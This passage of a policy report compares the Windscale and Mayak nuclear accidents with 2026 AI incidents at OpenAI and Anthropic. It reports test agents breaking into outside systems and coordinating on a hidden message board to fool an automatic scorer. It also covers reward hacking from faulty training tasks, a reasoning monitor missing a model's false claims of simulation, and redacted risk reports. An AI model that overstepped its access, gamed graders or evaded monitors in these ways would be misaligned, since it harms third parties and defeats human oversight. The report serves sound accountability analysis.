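Race models reduce a whole organization to one number, s, while sociologists who study accidents look at how a plant goes wrong. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their managers intend. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresees, and their processes are so tightly linked that one failure leads to the next before operators have time to understand what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the design of the system, though they may be rare.

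Windscale fits the first half of this description well. Operators turned on fans to deal with a burst cartridge, and the fans fed a fire no one had seen. Lead weights placed in the channels as a precaution against one problem may have made another worse. Windscale fits the second half less well, because the accident developed slowly enough that better instruments could have revealed the fire before anyone saw it.

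Mayak is a poor example of what Perrow calls a normal accident. The tanks floated and contaminated the cooling water, a surprise of the kind he describes. But the explosion followed from a known fault that went unrepaired for more than a year, so calling the accident inevitable would excuse the people who kept adding waste.

A more optimistic school holds that some organizations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. According to the essay *High reliability organizations* (2019), these organizations put safety first, keep independent backups, let the people closest to a problem act, and learn from near-misses. Cockcroft's filters at Windscale were one such backup. Windscale's staff were also free to act. Robertson could order the second heating himself, but without a manual or reliable readings, that freedom added to the danger. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal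 Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying how the American military handled nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's pessimism, because few organizations have had stronger reasons to avoid an accident. A review quoted by Princeton University Press calls what Sagan found in the archives "a disturbing history of near-catastrophes". Sagan argued that organizations often fail to learn from such events. People who expect blame report them selectively or not at all, and secrecy keeps the lessons from others who could use them.

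Mayak fits this account closely. The ministry's inquiry blamed the managers rather than the store's design, and secrecy kept outsiders from challenging that verdict or learning from it.

The evidence from Windscale on whether secrecy prevents learning is mixed. Its operators learned the wrong lesson from earlier anneals that had ended well, but secrecy had little to do with that. After the fire, American specialists quickly heard the technical lessons even though the Penney Report was secret. Openness does not guarantee learning either, since the hazard behind the Tomsk-7 explosion was already well known.

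The Penney inquiry also suggests that reducing one of Sagan's two obstacles can worsen the other. Its witnesses testified in private, and some spoke frankly about their fear and confusion, which they might not have done in public. An inquiry can protect such witnesses by keeping their names and testimony confidential while publishing what went wrong. Macmillan's government instead published the staff's "faults of judgment" and withheld most of the evidence that explained them.

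## Haste and disclosure at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

AI models under test at two American companies broke into the computers of outside organizations in 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed one break-in on 21 July. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, then searched its own records and found four more incidents, the earliest from January. These incidents did far less damage than the reactor fire at Windscale or the waste tank explosion at Mayak. But both companies have published enough for outsiders to ask whether a deadline led anyone to accept a risk, which warnings came first, who investigated and how soon the public heard. Historians ask the same questions about Windscale and Mayak. The comparison is original to this report. Writers on AI races have more often compared them with the Manhattan Project and the missile race of the late 1950s.

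### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

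Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk of helping someone make a weapon. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had also turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to provide some safeguards, since RAND had judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

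The company also spoke openly about competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports its argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic named its competitors as a reason for withdrawing a safety promise, which is very direct evidence of race pressure. It is weaker evidence that haste caused harm, because nobody has identified a model that the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop building, and the company had left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined.

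According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and some now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless. Anthropic's best answer is that it could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the missing safeguards loosely, but chose to admit the problem instead. That is a fair defense against a charge of bad faith, but it doesn't resolve the practical complaint. A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached.

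### Where Anthropic hurried and where it stopped

Anthropic's model training is a better place to look for the effects of haste. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks and reward it for succeeding, so it learns by trial and error. If a task is broken or has a loophole, the model can earn the reward by cheating, and it may carry that habit over to other work. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that by the spring it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them.

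In April the company froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use for faults and reinstated them only after repairs. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some faulty tasks still got through afterward, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms.

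A slower program would probably not have produced tasks faster than anyone could check them. It is less certain that this led to the break-ins. Anthropic suspected that the remaining faults in the tasks had contributed. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks they knew were faulty, and the model attacked outside systems in simulations. The company's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. But when researchers searched the real training data in September for the source of the behavior, they found no single cause.

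The freeze, like Cockcroft's filters at Windscale, was an expensive precaution, and Anthropic took it while facing strong competitors. It came two months after the company had given up its formal pledge to pause. In August Anthropic also reported that it had stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks after the July incidents. Both pauses were partial, and Anthropic alone decided when to end them.

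Britain hurried its hydrogen bomb to meet a single deadline, an expected test ban, while AI companies hurry to keep up with their rivals' releases and have less and less time to do so. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

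Better tools can speed up safety work, so fast progress isn't necessarily hasty, but checks that still depend on people can become rushed. At Anthropic, a person had to rule on each training task that the software flagged. If the number of tasks doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, each review gets half the time.

### Employees' fears about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared that executives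 would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how widely their colleagues share these fears. The warnings are also predictions, so they are hard to judge now, as Teller's was in 1948. People remember his because it came true. Still, these people work with the models, and the companies did not deny that the problem exists. The companies have also not released the models, which is evidence of some restraint.

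But limiting releases does not remove all the risk, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that withholds a model from customers but uses it for its own research keeps much of the advantage in speed and some of the danger, and outsiders have fewer chances to notice a fault. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July.

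### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing that model's hacking ability. It ran thousands of copies as agents, which carry out a task over many steps without supervision, and intended to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

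OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for six weeks. The company's technical report gives the dates:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software store, and shut it down |
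| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed with new restrictions |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | Staff connected their agents with the break-in at Hugging Face |

OpenAI writes that the people in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July, although others in the company had seen it twice. The warning either did not reach the people who could act on it or reached them without its importance being clear, and secrecy toward the public played no part in this.

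It is hard to tell whether haste played a part. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering a serious compromise, and one of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released. A release schedule is therefore a possible motive, but no published document mentions one. Another week's delay would probably have done little harm. In that respect the restart resembles Robertson's second heating at Windscale more than the 1952 decision to keep the piles running. Staff thought they had dealt with a familiar kind of problem and continued what they regarded as routine testing.

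Both accidents also happened during work intended to make a dangerous system safer. An anneal removed stored energy from the graphite, and OpenAI's test measured a dangerous ability so that the company could design safeguards against it. The test required OpenAI to switch off some of the protections it uses in its products, so the company relied on the isolation of the test computers.

### How OpenAI disclosed it, and who investigated

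Hugging Face announced on 16 July that intruders had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached any OpenAI data. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, one day after it identified the intruders as its own agents. On 29 July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement, according to Fortune (2026).

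OpenAI's own 37-page report followed on 26 August. It contains no code and leaves out the examples of agents' messages that the company had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report also omits the instructions the researchers gave the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders can't tell whether anybody had told the agents which systems were off limits.

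METR's investigators published their findings the same day. They had spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The company had first offered two days, then twice invited them back and provided more data. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove any non-public information from their report, though it let them say when it had removed something important. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models.

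METR found that the agents already had a way of producing answers to their test when they attacked Hugging Face, and that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder and other outlets had reported that the agents attacked to steal the answers.

The agreement covered only the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary Greenblatt wrote for his own organization, Redwood Research, makes clear that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its plans for repairs were out of scope. So no independent investigator has publicly examined why staff let the test continue on 27 June or restarted the tests on 7 July. Penney's committee had nearly the opposite terms. It could question managers about missing instructions and unfilled posts, but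 readers had to wait thirty years for its report.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some judgments in the drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. Even an honest investigator will feel this pressure if he or she needs the company's permission to return, and Penney's committee members, with their ties to the Authority, must have felt something like it. The Decoder reported that the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR had already urged companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

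### Anthropic's first account and its second

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own hacking tests for similar incidents two days later, on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found three. It contacted or tried to contact the affected organizations on 27 July, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By contrast, Hanford's managers didn't start learning from the explosion at Mayak until nearly 33 years after it happened, because the Soviet government had hidden it.

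The three incidents took much longer to discover than to disclose. The earliest dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so the intrusions could have stayed unknown for much longer without OpenAI's announcement.

The immediate cause was a misunderstanding in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, although an outside firm's test computers were connected. The company therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had treated real systems as part of the exercise. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

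On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. After rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss signs that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns. In July the company had said that, in the worst case, a model accessed a database with several hundred rows. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

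Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It had since widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found nothing else as severe.

The July account erred in favor of Anthropic's product, so it deserves some suspicion. But Anthropic explained that it had been trying to publish quickly, and within six weeks it had itself corrected the account and released the full record of the most worrying test. A quick account that a company is willing to revise is more useful than a polished one it won't change, provided readers treat the quick account as provisional.

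Anthropic tested whether monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the worst of them, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the software treated this as true. Like Windscale's misplaced thermocouples, the software was least reliable when the danger was greatest. Another system, which blocks actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably.

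### What Anthropic withheld from its risk reports

Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish regular assessments of the danger from its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a fuller private version and a redacted public one. The public version contains some embarrassing admissions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, they include a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored.

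METR's staff read the private version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic did not block or cut the review, although it could have.

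The rules changed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report. The company kept the right to remove confidential information. The next study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers.

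This reason is more respectable than Macmillan's. If racing is dangerous, a company does some good by not helping its rivals go faster. METR could also tell readers that evidence was missing and describe what kind, whereas readers of the White Paper had no way of knowing about the polonium.

The need to keep information from competitors doesn't justify everything that Anthropic left out of its public risk report. In that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". As Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. Publishing that doubt would have taught a competitor almost nothing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a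 low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

### The four cases compared

| | Windscale fire | Mayak explosion | OpenAI break-in | Anthropic break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Hydrogen bomb before a possible test ban | Matching the American stockpile | Rival companies | Rival companies |
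| Earlier warning | Unexplained heat in 1952 | Tank's cooler shut off in 1956 | Alerts in June and July | Faulty training tasks known by April |
| Time until the operators knew | About 53 hours after the second heating began | At once | 9 days after the break-in began | Up to 7 months |
| First public account by those responsible | White Paper after 4 weeks | Almost 32 years | 1 day after identifying the cause | 6 days after finding the first three |
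| Investigators | Committee appointed by the operator | The ministry that ran the plant | OpenAI; METR on the agents only | Anthropic; METR inquiry agreed |
| Important omissions | Criticism of management, tritium, polonium | Everything until 1989 | Instructions to the agents; reasons for restarting | Most of the test records |

In 1957 the operators knew within days that they had an accident, but their governments took decades to tell the full story. In 2026 the main delay was in detection. The companies took between nine days and seven months to find out what had happened, then spoke about it within about a week. Laws that require prompt reporting do little to speed up detection.

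### Reporting and whistleblower laws

California, New York and the European Union now have rules requiring the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report some incidents. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of its definition of such an incident covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that exposes passwords and data could fall outside it. The reports are exempt from public-records requests.

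New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents but takes effect only in January 2027. In the EU, developers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. That duty concerns models on the European market, so it is doubtful that it applies to a research prototype that never leaves the company, such as OpenAI's internal model.

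SB 53 also protects employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. It offers little protection to an engineer in another department, or to anyone who talks to a journalist, as Mills's sources did. European whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

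Anthropic wants governments to go further and coordinate the pace of development. Its critics doubt how far it would accept binding rules. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

### Race, resilience and secrecy

People who think competition is making AI companies cut corners can cite Anthropic's abandoned pledge, its unvetted training tasks and employees' fears. Their opponents can cite the month-long freeze, the delayed training run and the models that remain unreleased. The first group has the stronger case on motive, because Anthropic itself says it would like everyone to slow down and can't safely do so alone. Neither side can show much about results, because no one knows how many incidents the same companies would have had without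 rivals.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the race is the right thing to worry about. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by ordinary means. They would focus mostly on resilience, helping hospitals, banks and other institutions withstand failures that nobody predicted. The Hugging Face break-in gives their argument some support, because the victim detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew of any connection. The Anthropic incidents weaken their argument, because at least two of the organizations whose systems the models entered did not notice. Institutions also need news of accidents to build resilience, so even on this view companies should disclose them quickly.

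Others defend some secrecy as a safety measure. Anthropic says its recent models are capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and a detailed account of how agents escaped from a test could help a criminal repeat the escape. Victims also have a claim to privacy, which is why the company held back most of its records of the incidents. These are good reasons to withhold methods, passwords and names, but not the dates of warnings, the reasons for a restart or the number of staff reviewing alerts.

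### Where the comparison with 1957 is weak

OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies. They can't classify a document, close a road or order a newspaper not to publish, and Hugging Face was free to publish its own account before OpenAI had worked out what had happened. Both companies also answer to customers and investors, who may punish a company for an accident or for concealing one. Neither has a monopoly like the Authority's in Britain, so a disclosure by one company can embarrass another into investigating. For these reasons, the record of 1957 is too pessimistic a guide to what AI companies will disclose. It may be a better guide if governments take over the most advanced AI work for military reasons.

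The engineering also differs. Unlike the Windscale pile, an AI model can respond to the measures people take to contain it, and it can write misleading explanations for its operators. Hampshire's lesson from Windscale is that dangers can arise when people combine complex systems that each have their own risks. That lesson still applies well to thousands of agents sharing one software store.

The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. Radioactivity has a standard unit, the becquerel, and anyone with the right instrument can measure it. This let stations across Europe record the Windscale plume and ecologists in Tennessee work out from Soviet journals what kind of plant had contaminated a lake. AI danger has no comparable unit, and Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own models had passed its thresholds. METR's estimate of the company's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9,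 depending on how its staff did the analysis.

Outsiders also have less evidence to work from. The break-in at Hugging Face left evidence on the company's own servers, so the company could write 23 pages about it. The agents' activity in May and June took place mostly on OpenAI's machines, and the public knows about it only because OpenAI chose to describe it.
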